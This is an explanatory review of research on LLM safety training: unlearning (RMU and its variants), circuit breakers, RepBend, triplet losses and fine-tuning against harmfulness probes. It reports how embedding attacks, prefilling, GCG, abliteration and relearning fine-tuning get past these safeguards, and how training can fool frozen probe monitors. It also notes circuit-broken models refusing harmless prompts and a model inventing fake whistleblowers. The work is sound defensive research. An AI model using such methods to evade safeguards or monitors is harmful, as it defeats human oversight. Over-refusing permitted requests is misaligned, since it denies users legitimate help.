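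RMU may have failed in these layers because adding a vector removes little of the loss when activations are long. For example, an activation of length 20 at right angles to u has a squared distance from the target of 400 + 42.25 = 442.25. Adding the whole target vector lowers this only to 400, a drop of about 10 percent, and lowering it further requires cancelling the text's own content. The failure is what one would expect if RMU had succeeded elsewhere by adding a vector. This isn't conclusive, because the retain loss, with a weight of 1,200, may also have held the activations in place.

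Dang and colleagues solved the problem with Adaptive RMU, which replaces c·u with β‖M₀‖·u so that the target is always β times as long as the original activation for that text. With β = 5 at layer 7, Zephyr scored 23.7 percent on biosecurity and 26.5 percent on cybersecurity, compared with 28.8 percent on both for ordinary RMU. Its MMLU score was slightly lower, at 55.0 percent instead of 56.8 percent. At layers 11 to 31, average accuracy was 15.6 percent lower than with RMU on biosecurity and 9.6 percent lower on cybersecurity.

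Scaling the target did not make every layer suitable for unlearning. On Llama-3-8B, Adaptive RMU cut the biosecurity score from 71.2 to 28.2 percent at layer 5, but only to 65.1 percent at layer 10 and 69.6 percent at layer 25. Developers still have to find β by trial and error.

The choice of harmless text mattered even more. When Dang and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia articles with harmless texts from biology and computing, Adaptive RMU had almost no effect at most layers. At layer 7, Zephyr's biosecurity score was 62.6 percent, barely below the original 63.7. At layers 6 and 10, the score fell to near guessing, but MMLU also fell, to about 30 percent. The hazardous and harmless texts now shared much of their vocabulary, and the model apparently could not learn when to produce the random vector and when to leave the activation unchanged.

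### Words that trigger the vector

If the model relies on such cues, they should also lower its accuracy on harmless questions that contain them. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) replaced one of the wrong answers in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the hazardous texts. Compared with the original model, accuracy fell by 19.0 percent with RMU and by 30.2 percent with Adaptive RMU, even though the new option is usually absurd and should, if anything, make a question easier. Models trained with longer random targets did worse on these questions, so the long targets that make RMU work in deeper layers also make it more fragile.

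Dang and colleagues compare the effect to a backdoor, in which a trigger planted during training makes a model behave differently. In their view, unlearning hides knowledge behind such a trigger rather than erasing it. Methods that train on outputs instead of activations, by treating hazardous answers as examples of what not to say, are also fragile and lost 43.3 percent on average.

Dang and colleagues' remedy adds a little random noise to the original activations in the retain loss, so that the model learns to tolerate small disturbances. This recovered 34.2 percent of the lost accuracy for RMU and 81.7 percent for Adaptive RMU, while the WMDP scores and the scores on unaltered MMLU questions stayed about the same. In theory, the probability that the noise cancels the effect of a trigger word is at most about one half. The remedy makes the model less sensitive to the trigger but leaves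 the hazardous knowledge in place, and Dang and colleagues do not present it as a way to erase that knowledge.

### Moving the change to minor components

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked why fine-tuning undoes unlearning so easily. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies and ranks them by how much variation each accounts for. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few dominant components accounted for most of the variation in activations on the hazardous texts. Unlearning changed the activations mainly along these components, and fine-tuning on related text often reversed more than 90 percent of that change. Changes along the minor components were more likely to last.

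In a linear approximation of training, the share of the change that fine-tuning reverses along one component is about

1 − exp(−kσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along that component, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and k is a constant. If fine-tuning reverses 99 percent of the change along a component with a variance of 100, it reverses only about 4.5 percent along one with a variance of 1 in the same time. RMU's cheap solution looks especially exposed, because it makes nearly the same change to every hazardous text, and fine-tuning on some of them can reverse it for all.

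Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) therefore deletes the mean direction and the leading components from the activation before computing the forget loss. Changes along those directions no longer lower the loss, which pushes training towards the others. Xiao and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning the unlearned models on 80 percent of the hazardous facts and asking about the remaining 20 percent. They combined it with CIR, a method that filters dominant directions out of the weight updates, and compared it with SAM, which looks for weights whose performance survives small changes. The original model scored 57.6 percent on cybersecurity and 64.0 percent on biosecurity. The table gives scores after unlearning and then after fine-tuning:

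| Method | Cybersecurity | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 27.9 → 47.6 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 → 43.3 | 32.2 → 39.5 |
| RMU + CIR + SAM | 24.7 → 49.2 | 24.2 → 33.0 |

MCU hardly helped RMU on its own and made a clear difference only when combined with CIR, and SAM did better on biosecurity. The lowest scores came from a different forget loss, which makes MLP outputs perpendicular to the original ones. With this loss, CIR and MCU, the scores after fine-tuning were 31.6 percent on cybersecurity and 26.4 percent on biosecurity. Replacing MCU with SAM lowered the cybersecurity score to 28.5 percent.

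A control experiment with this other loss provides the best support for the idea itself. Deleting 32 dominant components before computing the loss gave the 31.6 percent on cybersecurity, while deleting 32 middle-ranking components gave 36.9 percent and deleting 32 random directions gave 37.6 percent. The choice of which directions to spare therefore seems to matter, but only by five or six points.

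### How much was masking

For Zephyr-7B, masking accounts for at least about 71 percent of RMU's effect on biosecurity and 45 percent of its effect on cybersecurity. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B after plain RMU produced the opposite order, with the model regaining about 90 percent of its lost score on cybersecurity and 62 percent on biosecurity. The two experiments used different models and different selections of questions. RMU also did far more general damage to Llama than to Zephyr, lowering Llama's MMLU score from 65.1 to about 50 percent, and some of that damage may have affected the hazardous subjects too.

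Fine-tuning can also add knowledge that the model never had. After another unlearning method, which trains the model to make hazardous text less probable, fine-tuning raised the biosecurity score to 69.0 percent, five points above the original model's. The fine-tuning figures of 62 and 90 percent may therefore overstate how much knowledge was hidden, while the ablation figures probably understate it. Neither experiment shows whether the 29 percent on biosecurity and 55 percent on cybersecurity that Zephyr did not recover was gone. Fine-tuning the ablated model on a few hazardous facts and testing it on others would help answer this, since knowledge still in the later layers should return quickly.

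## Circuit breakers: pushing harmful activations away from their old direction

RMU needs a target vector of the right length, and finding that length takes trial and error. Representation Rerouting, the main circuit-breaker method from Zou and colleagues, uses no target vector. It trains the model's activations on harmful text to stop pointing in their original direction, without specifying a new one. Unlike unlearning, it is meant to make the model break down partway through a harmful answer, like a circuit breaker cutting the current, regardless of which attack started the answer.

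### The loss, line by line

Training compares two copies of the model: the frozen original, with activations h, and the copy under training, with activations h′. Step t out of T goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of harmful texts and a batch of harmless ones.
2. On the harmful texts, compute the rerouting loss, ReLU(cos(h, h′)).
3. On the harmless texts, compute the retain loss, ‖h − h′‖.
4. Minimise c_s × rerouting loss + c_r × retain loss, with c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T.

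The cosine, h·h′ / (‖h‖‖h′‖), is 1 when the two activations point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The ReLU turns negative cosines into 0, so moving the activations past a right angle doesn't reduce the loss any further.

The two weights always add up to α. For Llama-3-8B, α was 10 and T was 150, so the weights on rerouting and retaining start close to 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and end at 5 each. Early in training, the harmful activations can move a long way because the retain loss has little weight. Later steps give more weight to keeping harmless activations where they were.

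Zou and colleagues apply the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, to both the user's text and the answer. They add LoRA adapters to layers 0 to 20, so the last 11 of the model's 32 layers keep their original weights. Training takes about 20 minutes on one GPU.

An uncensored language model wrote the harmful requests and answers. Llama-3 already refuses most harmful requests, so a text that opens with one may never trigger the internal state that produces a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues therefore added harmful answers with the requests removed, which lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8 to 2.5 percent.

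### Results and the choice of loss

The table gives attack success rates in percent, before and after Representation Rerouting. In PAIR, another language model rewrites the request. The embedding attack changes the model's input vectors instead of the words.

| Test | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 → 4.9 | 12.4 → 1.2 |
| Attacker supplies the answer's opening words | 95.0 → 4.9 | 84.9 → 3.3 |
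| GCG | 88.7 → 11.2 | 44.5 → 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 → 23.3 | 18.7 → 7.5 |
| Embedding attack | 92.1 → 15.7 | 80.4 → 9.6 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 → 9.8 | 38.1 → 3.8 |

Training used none of these attacks. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, Mistral's score fell from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama-3's from 8.05 to 8.00. In a model that accepts images, the method reduced harmful answers under attack from 91.0 to 14.3 percent.

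Zou and colleagues chose the cosine loss after trying alternatives, because it trained more reliably and did less damage to the model's abilities. On Llama-3, RMU's loss did not converge. Pushing activations towards a new random direction at every step did converge, but left an average attack success rate of 9.7 percent, against 2.5 percent for the cosine loss. On Mistral, RMU's loss converged and gave a lower attack success rate than the cosine loss, 2.8 percent against 7.0, but it reduced the MT-Bench score to 7.1, compared with 7.5 for the cosine loss.

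### Why the cosine leaves length free

Suppose a harmful text produced the activation (5, 0) before training, and training adds (0, 100). The new activation is (5, 100), with a norm of about 100.1. Its cosine with the old one is 5/100.1, or about 0.05, so the rerouting loss has fallen by 95 percent even though the component along the old activation is still 5.

Training can also rotate the activation to (0, 5), which makes the cosine 0 and leaves the norm unchanged. Even (−5, 0) has zero loss because the ReLU sets its negative cosine to 0, although it holds the old content with the sign flipped.

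As an activation grows longer, the loss pushes less strongly to remove what is left of the old content. For an activation (x, y), where x is the component along the old direction, the slope of the cosine with respect to x is y²/(x² + y²)^(3/2). This is about 0.071 at (5, 5) and 0.010 at (5, 100), so the push to shrink x is about a seventh as strong at the longer activation.

The retain loss does not prevent any of this, as long as the model can tell harmful text from harmless text and changes only the harmful activations. Normalisation reduces the 5 in (5, 100) to about 0.05. Layers 21 to 31 are not trained, so they cannot learn to amplify that value or to read (0, 5) from its new direction. Either change at layer 20 should therefore disrupt the output, as the method intends, while leaving the content available to anything that can adapt, such as a refitted probe or further fine-tuning. A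 turn at layer 10 could have less effect, because layers 11 to 20 are trainable and could learn to undo it.

### Longer activations, read two ways

Zou and colleagues note that the loss does not directly control the activation norms, but that these "often dramatically increase" once the circuit breaker takes effect. They plotted cosines and norms for a handful of prompts in which the model had to continue a harmful answer. In most of these, the cosines changed sharply from layer 10 onwards, before the model had generated any words. For one prompt, the norms grew at layer 20 but not significantly at layer 10, so the cosine can fall without much growth in the norm.

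Zou and colleagues consider this the intended result. They wanted activations that are useless for producing harmful text, and the model does switch to meaningless output. The change is also easy to detect, so a developer could use it as a signal to stop the answer and tell the user why.

Detecting and stopping harmful output may not require retraining the model. Zou and colleagues trained probes on the original models' activations and stopped generation whenever a probe flagged a token as harmful. With a small neural network as the probe, the average attack success rate over five tests fell from 80.6 to 14.3 percent on Mistral and from 32.6 to 6.8 percent on Llama-3. Rerouting lowered the rates to 11.2 and 3.1 percent, with a similar rate of refusals on ordinary conversations. However, the attackers did not know about the probe and did not try to fool it.

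The growth could also have a less favourable explanation, which is that the model still computes the harmful answer but a large added vector masks it, as partly happened with RMU.

### Measurements that would decide between them

The simplest measurement is the component of the new activation along the old one, which equals the new norm times the cosine. For (5, 100) it is 100.1 × 0.05, or 5, so none of the original component has been removed. Zou and colleagues plotted the norm and the cosine but did not report their product. In one of their Mistral examples, the cosines fell only slightly while the activation norms in later layers rose dramatically. If a norm doubles while the cosine falls from 1 to 0.9, the component along the old activation grows by 80 percent. Finding a large component would not establish whether later layers use it.

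Ablating the vector that training added, as in the RMU experiment, would test that, but nobody seems to have published this for a circuit-broken model. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because ablating one direction cannot undo training that turned each activation differently.

Probes refitted to a circuit-broken model can still detect harmfulness in its activations. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to distinguish tokens in harmful answers from tokens in harmless ones. Accuracy was 99.7 percent on the last layer of the original Llama-3 and 99.9 percent on layer 20 of the circuit-broken version. Tokens from the same answer could appear in both the training and test data, which may have inflated both figures.

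This result doesn't favour either account, though. Training moves harmful activations away and keeps harmless ones in place, so the two groups should be easy to separate even if the details of the harmful answer are gone. Probing for those details, such as which step of the instructions comes next, would be more informative.

### Stronger attacks

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the embedding attack with a few changes and succeeded on 100 percent of requests against both released models. Zou and colleagues had reported 15.7 percent for Mistral and 9.6 percent for Llama-3. Part of the increase came from judging about 20 answers per request; before that change, the rates were 57.2 and 51.7 percent. The full attack also succeeded every time on three ordinary models, so the weakness is not unique to circuit breakers. It mainly affects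 models with public weights, because an attacker needs access to the input vectors.

The measured success rate of an attack depends heavily on the judge. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) ran their own embedding attacks on the circuit-broken Llama-3 and scored the answers with two automatic judges. The HarmBench judge, which Schwinn and Geisler had also used, counted 90.2 percent as successes. StrongREJECT, which grades how harmful an answer is, counted 29.3 percent. Simko and colleagues think the HarmBench judge often scores an answer by its opening words, even if the rest is nonsense. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 answers by hand and found only one that the judge had wrongly counted as harmful, so the two teams' attacks may also have differed in quality.

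Even by the stricter count, 12 of 41 requests produced a substantially harmful answer. The attack changes only the input, so the weights must still hold what the model needs to write such answers, even after rerouting. This result does not show whether a disrupted activation still contains that information, because the attack may have worked by keeping the activations from taking the form that sets off the circuit breaker.

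*Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites benchmark results in which circuit breakers were the state of the art for resisting harmful fine-tuning. However, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), fine-tuning has consistently undone the best unlearning and safety training within dozens of steps, and the most resistant methods have lasted only several hundred steps when outsiders tested them.

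### The cost on harmless prompts

In an independent test, the released Llama-3 model refused more harmless requests than the original. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, refusals rose from 4 to 38.5 percent. They rose less on WildChat, a collection of real conversations, from 5.5 to 9 percent. Zou and colleagues had reported a similar rise on WildChat, from 2.2 to 6.2 percent.

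The model seemed to react to particular words. For example, it refused to help someone with Covid who asked for treatment "without breaking the law". Word-matching can't be the whole explanation, because the model also refused harmful requests that contained no such words and harmful requests in French. Still, a model that refuses more readily will resist more attacks, so some of the measured robustness may come from a lower threshold for refusing.

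The loss itself may not cause the refusals. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave several models harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. The original Llama-3 complied with 92.0 percent of them, and the released circuit-broken model complied with 52.4 percent. A version that Yousefpour and colleagues trained with the same method on their own data complied with 89.2 percent. It was nearly as robust as the released model, with an average attack success rate of 8.6 percent compared with 8.0 percent.

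A third set of circuit-broken models often produced gibberish instead. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that its circuit-broken Llama-3 answered 77.1 percent of OR-Bench prompts with gibberish, and its Mistral 22.1 percent. The Llama-3 model's refusal rate was 48.6 percentage points lower than the original's, which would look like an improvement if only refusals were counted. Its MT-Bench score fell by just 0.18, so the problem was barely visible there too. Depending on how developers train it, a circuit-broken model can evidently refuse too much, produce gibberish or do neither.

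Damage of this kind may also make a safeguard easier to reverse. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) applied the same fine-tuning attack after each of 50 unlearning runs. The attack could reverse only the unlearning that took place after performance on harmless text had worsened by 0.1 percent. The runs did not test circuit breakers, but a model that answers most borderline prompts with gibberish has presumably worsened by much more than that.

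### Representation Bending: a loss without a floor

Rerouting tolerates longer activations, and its best-known successor rewards them. Yousefpour and colleagues replaced the cosine with a plain distance. Let v_s be the change in activation on text with safe answers and v_u the change on text with unsafe answers. Representation Bending, or RepBend, minimises

½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − β·sim + γ·KL

where sim is the average cosine between the new activations on pairs of unsafe prompts, and KL is a KL anchor on safe text. The similarity term is meant to make the model respond to unsafe prompts in one consistent way, ideally with a refusal.

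The second term has no lower limit. Moving (5, 0) to (5, 100) contributes −100α to the loss, and moving it to (5, 1000) contributes −1000α, though both moves leave the original first coordinate unchanged. Rotating it to (0, 5) contributes only about −7α, since the distance is √50. Adding the same long vector to every harmful activation also makes them all point in nearly the same direction, which satisfies the similarity term. The growth stops because Yousefpour and colleagues train for a fixed number of steps.

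RepBend reduced the average attack success rate across eight benchmarks from 60.6 to 3.3 percent on Mistral and from 34.0 to 3.1 percent on Llama-3. The released circuit-broken models averaged 11.7 and 8.0 percent, respectively.

Yousefpour and colleagues also examined the model with the logit lens, which applies the output head to activations at intermediate layers to show which word the model would predict from them. When they forced the Llama-3 version to begin a harmful answer, the lens showed random words with low confidence. Activations on harmful and harmless prompts had also moved further apart, especially in later layers. The researchers tentatively suggest that training may have eliminated the unsafe region of activation space. Norm inflation would produce the same two observations, since a large added vector would increase distances and dominate the lens's output. They also found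 that fine-tuning on unsafe data brought the harmful content back, which is evidence against the region having been eliminated.

### The triplet loss: adding a margin

Simko and colleagues borrowed a loss from image recognition that compares two distances. It asks an activation a to be closer to a chosen point p than to another point n by at least a margin m:

ReLU(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

For harmful text, a triplet loss pushes each new activation away from its old value and toward the average of the new harmful activations. Once the activation is farther from its old value than from that average by a set margin, this term is 0 and the push ends. For harmless text, a second triplet loss keeps each activation close to its old value and far from the harmful average. A KL term also keeps the model's outputs on harmless text close to those of the original model.

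Two theorems relate the three methods. The first derives the circuit-breaker loss from the triplet loss by setting two of the four distances to zero. With cosine distance (1 − cos) and a margin of 1, the harmful triplet becomes ReLU(0 − (1 − cos) + 1) = ReLU(cos). The harmless triplet reduces to the retain loss.

The second theorem covers RepBend without its KL anchor. Simko and colleagues use plain distance from the old activation and make the margin so large that the ReLU never sets the loss to zero. The margin is then a constant that doesn't affect training, and the loss can decrease without limit. RepBend's similarity term corresponds to the pull towards the harmful average, because making activations more similar to one another also brings each closer in direction to their mean.

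A finite margin limits the growth but does not require the model to remove information from the harmful activations. For example, suppose two harmful activations start at (5, 0) and (−5, 0) and a harmless one at (0, −5), with Euclidean distance and both margins set to 100. Adding (0, 105) to the harmful activations moves them to (5, 105) and (−5, 105), and their average is (0, 105). Each is 5 from the average and 105 from its old position, so the harmful loss is ReLU(5 − 105 + 100) = 0. The harmless activation stays in place, 110 from the harmful average, so its loss is ReLU(0 − 110 + 100) = 0. This translation satisfies the whole objective without changing the first coordinate, which distinguishes the two harmful texts.

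A large margin can require longer activations. Simko and colleagues note that cosine distance ignores length, so they combine it with ordinary distance and set the margins to 500 and 1,500. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so nearly all of the required difference must come from ordinary distance. If the old activation was short by comparison, the new one must be long. This follows from the formula, but Simko and colleagues did not report norms or test whether the old content survived.

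They compared the released versions of the earlier methods with their own on Llama-3-8B. The last row adds adversarial training, in which a small module perturbs activations to make the model comply. GSM8K is a test of school-level arithmetic problems. All figures are percentages:

| Defence | Embedding attack, HarmBench judge | Embedding attack, StrongREJECT judge | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
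| None | 100.0 | 90.2 | 75.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 90.2 | 29.3 | 75.4 |
| RepBend | 73.2 | 39.0 | 49.1 |
| Triplet | 65.9 | 12.2 | 74.3 |
| Triplet with adversarial training | 75.6 | 4.9 | 74.9 |

Each method was tested on only 41 requests, so the StrongREJECT column represents 12 successful attacks against circuit breakers, 5 against the triplet loss and 2 with adversarial training. The RepBend model did worse at arithmetic because it sometimes produced gibberish partway through a harmless calculation. A triplet model without the separation between harmless and harmful activations, which resembles RepBend with a margin, scored 73.8 percent on GSM8K, and only 7.3 percent of attacks on it succeeded by the StrongREJECT measure. The margin probably helped, though this model also used different distances from RepBend.

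The gains were smaller on Mistral. Compared with circuit breakers, the triplet loss lowered the StrongREJECT figure from 41.5 to 34.1 percent but raised the HarmBench figure from 85.4 to 97.6 percent.

Wertheizer and colleagues also tested these successors. After training with the triplet loss, Llama-3 produced gibberish on 28.4 percent of OR-Bench prompts and Mistral on 33.6 percent. Mistral's score on MMLU, the general exam, dropped by 32.3 points, although it had hardly changed in Simko and colleagues' own evaluation. After training with RepBend, Llama-3 produced gibberish on 0.1 percent of prompts and Mistral on 10.0 percent.

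### Pushing away the relations between texts

AnchorRep's own loss blocks some of the shortcuts. It compares how the activations for a set of harmful prompts relate to one another in the model being trained and in a different, frozen model. Training lowers the similarity between these two patterns, measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is close to 1 when prompts that are similar in one model are also similar in the other, and close to 0 when the two patterns have nothing in common.

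Uniformly translating, rotating or rescaling the harmful activations can't lower this loss, because none of these changes alters the pattern of relations. Adding a different long vector to each prompt's activations can still lower it while leaving the old content in place.

Wertheizer and colleagues added losses that pull harmful activations towards a refusal direction and protect harmless ones. This reduced the success rate of attacks transferred from other models to at most 1.1 percent on five models, with no gibberish on OR-Bench. Embedding attacks still succeeded 40 to 88 percent of the time on the two largest models. It is also unclear how much of the safety comes from the CKA term. When they removed it on Mistral, the transferred attacks still failed, but refusals on OR-Bench rose by 32.4 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for the full method.

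## Fine-tuning against a harmfulness probe

Circuit breakers and their successors compare a model's activations with its earlier activations. A probe gives training a more direct target, a score computed from the activations for how harmful the text appears. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, researchers from ETH Zurich and Tübingen trained models to lower this score, using both fixed probes and probes they refitted as the model changed. With fixed probes, the loss fell to zero through a translation of the activations, which the researchers could observe as it happened.

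### Models, probe and loss

The team started from two models that comply with most harmful requests. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 does so as released. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to refuse them, so the team first used directional ablation to remove its refusal direction, a procedure known as abliteration.

They trained the probe on answers from BeaverTails, a dataset that labels answers as safe or unsafe, and gave each token the label of its answer. The probe reads layer 19 and computes z = w·h/s + b, where s is the typical norm of the activations. The team measured s once and then left it alone. A positive z means harmful. Fine-tuning lasted 50 steps, each of which went as follows:

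1. The model writes its own answers, of up to 256 tokens, to eight harmful and eight benign prompts.
2. The probe scores the answer tokens, and the hinge loss max(0, 1 + z) penalises every score above −1.
3. A KL anchor on 16 benign exchanges adds to the loss, with a weight of 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama.
4. The gradient of the combined loss updates LoRA adapters of rank 64 in every layer.

The hinge loss has zero gradient for a token once its score is below −1. Training with cross-entropy, whose gradient never quite reaches zero, gave similar results.

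Unlike circuit breakers, this set-up has no retain loss, so harmless activations can move freely as long as the outputs on benign text stay the same. It also trains the layers after the probe, which RMU and circuit breakers leave frozen. Those layers can learn to cancel a change at layer 19, so the model can shift its activations and still answer as before.

### A shift of three

Suppose harmful text scores +2 and harmless text scores −2. The loss, max(0, 1 + score), is 3 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text. If training moves every activation by the same vector, so that every score drops by 3, harmful text scores −1, harmless text scores −5, and both losses are zero. The scores are still 4 apart, and a cut-off at −3 separates the two groups as well as a cut-off at 0 did before. *LEACE* proved that linear classifiers become useless only when the class means coincide, and this shift does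 not change the difference between the means.

The loss would also be zero if the model stopped writing harmful answers and everything it wrote scored −2, so the loss alone does not show which outcome occurred.

There is reason to expect fine-tuning to shift all activations before it learns to move only the harmful ones. The gradient of the loss with respect to the activation is w/s for every token that scores above −1. All the harmful tokens therefore get the same push, which an adapter can reproduce by adding one fixed vector to every activation. To move only the harmful tokens, the adapter would have to respond to harmfulness. The probe loss doesn't penalize shifting the harmless tokens too, because their loss is zero both before and after the shift.

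LoRA adapters seem to learn such vectors easily. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compared the vectors an adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example with those it added at 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of them lay along a single line. But those models had learned other tasks, and nobody has repeated the measurement on the models from the probe study.

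Norm inflation doesn't help reduce this loss. Because s is fixed, doubling an activation doubles w·h/s, so with b = 0 a harmful score of +2 becomes +4.

### What the frozen probe recorded

With frozen probes, the probe loss went to zero, but both models' average StrongREJECT scores, which here run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful), stayed above 0.40 for every kind of probe. The frozen probe's mean scores on harmful and benign answers fell together, and the harmful mean crossed the fixed boundary to the safe side. A plot of Llama's activations over the first five steps shows them moving together against the direction w, with the harmful and benign points still apart.

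*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a 2026 ICML abstract that probably describes an earlier version of the same work, gives the same explanation.

The plots show translation, but they cover only the probe's score and one other dimension out of several thousand, so other changes may also have occurred. The classes stayed separable, since a refitted linear probe on Llama reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.89 before training.

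The team also tried a more elaborate detector, a "polytope", which is a set of linear probes that together enclose a safe region. Harmless text has to pass all of them, and harmful text has to fail at least one. In the non-linear version, a learned encoder transforms the activation before it reaches the 16 probes. When the team froze this detector, the models stayed about as harmful as with a single frozen probe.

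### Refitting the probe at every step

The other two regimes refit the probe on the BeaverTails answers as the model changes. In the continuously updated regime, the probe trains for another 2,000 steps from its current weights. In the retrained regime, it trains from scratch for 5,000 steps.

In the example, refitting the probe after the shift moves its boundary from 0 to −3 on the old scale. Harmful text then scores +2 again, and its loss returns to 3, the same as before the shift.

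The table gives StrongREJECT scores on 40 harmful requests from ClearHarm. The team picked the checkpoints using a different set, JailbreakBench, taking the least harmful one that kept at least 95 percent of the original model's average score on general tests. "Opening" means that the attacker supplied the first words of the answer.

| Training | Mistral, direct | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, opening | Llama, direct | Llama, GCG | Llama, opening |
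|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Updated probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Retrained probe | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Frozen polytope | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Updated polytope | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Retrained polytope | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

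Refitting clearly matters, but it is much less clear which way of refitting is better, because the ranking on Llama reverses between the single probe and the polytope. The scores are also noisy. In a second evaluation on the same requests, the Llama model trained with an updated probe scored 0.35 instead of 0.22, and the one trained with a frozen probe scored 0.58 instead of 0.53.

The GCG scores are weaker evidence than the scores for attacks that supply the opening of the answer. The untrained Llama scored 0.76 when asked directly and 0.34 under GCG, so the attack string mostly interferes with a model that already complies. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with its refusal training intact, scored 0.09 on direct requests but 0.59 when an attacker started the answer. With the updated polytope, the score under that same attack was 0.07.

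Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable. It did worse on this test, scoring 0.76 on Llama after 5,000 pairs. None of the attackers tailored their attack to the probe, and the team does not claim that the models are secure.

### How far the direction turned

During training, the updated and retrained probes turned by up to about 90 degrees from their starting direction. The team takes this as a sign that the probes were following a rotating representation of harmfulness. That may well be right, but probes can point in very different directions even when the model doesn't change. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained ten probes on separate samples of activations from one unchanged model. The average cosine between them was 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees.

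Each of those probes was trained from scratch on only 500 examples, so they probably varied more than a probe that continues from its previous weights. Still, the angle between two probes overstates how far the feature has turned if many directions separate the classes almost equally well. Refitting the probe repeatedly on a fixed model would give a baseline for that angle.

### What the models write instead

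The models trained with updated probes explicitly refused in at most 1 percent of their responses at the selected checkpoints. The other responses were mostly of three kinds: soft refusals that steer towards something harmless, answers that look compliant but contain nothing usable, and disrupted text. One model answered a request about a bomb with a dessert recipe. Another was asked for a strategy for posting fake product reviews, and it announced the strategy and then counted upwards from 1.

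The models often produced disrupted text, especially Mistral, and the team compares it to the output of circuit-broken models. StrongREJECT gives such text a low score because nobody could use it to cause harm, so it accounts for part of Mistral's drop from 0.73 to 0.01. The loss only penalizes certain activations, so it doesn't favor a refusal over a string of numbers.

The trained models refused at most 6 percent of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The test sorts answers into compliance, partial refusal and refusal, so it has no category for the gibberish that some circuit-broken models produced on such prompts.

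The results for honesty were more coherent. The team trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against updated probes for deception at 16 layers. They tested it on MASK, a benchmark that elicits a model's beliefs and then pressures it to contradict them. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a linear probe, 0.70 with the non-linear polytope and 0.75 with a polytope that used no encoder. Given a prompt to write an article proving that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and a suppressed memo, while the model trained with the non-linear polytope objected that the animal was real.

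These gains are probably somewhat inflated. The team tested checkpoints on 100 MASK items, chose the one with the highest honesty score among those that kept 95 percent of the original model's general ability, and reported its score on the same items. Choosing the highest of up to 30 noisy scores tends to select one raised by chance, but this effect is too small to explain the whole rise from 0.47 to 0.75.

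### How easily the harm comes back

The safety gained from updated probes withstood abliteration but not another attack. Abliteration changed the trained models' StrongREJECT scores by between −0.03 and +0.07, while it raised the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.09 to 0.76. The trained models' resistance is less surprising given that they rarely refuse, since abliteration works by finding directions that produce refusals.

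Ordinary fine-tuning undid the training completely. The team fine-tuned the Llama checkpoints on 400 benign conversations. After 75 steps, the score of the model trained with the updated polytope had risen from 0.09 to 0.83, above the 0.76 of the abliterated model it came from. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct barely changed, going from 0.11 to 0.12. With harmful conversations mixed in, every model scored between 0.66 and 0.87.

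Training against the updated probes therefore changed what the models write without removing their ability to write harmful answers. The team suggests, but did not test, that the adapter made a small change to the weights that further training overrode. The disrupted answers are consistent with this explanation, because a model that has lost an ability should not regain it from training on unrelated conversations.

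### The same AUROC after failure and success

The AUROC of a refitted probe did not distinguish successful training from unsuccessful training. For Llama and the linear probe, the best AUROC of a refitted probe was 0.90 after frozen training, updated training and retraining. For Mistral the figures were 0.88, 0.87 and 0.88, even though its harmfulness score was 0.61 after training with the frozen probe and 0.06 with the updated one.

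Much of the explanation is probably that the measurements use different text. The training loss applied to answers that the model wrote itself, whereas the team fitted and tested these probes on BeaverTails answers, which are the same for every model. A high AUROC therefore shows that the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text when it reads answers it didn't write.

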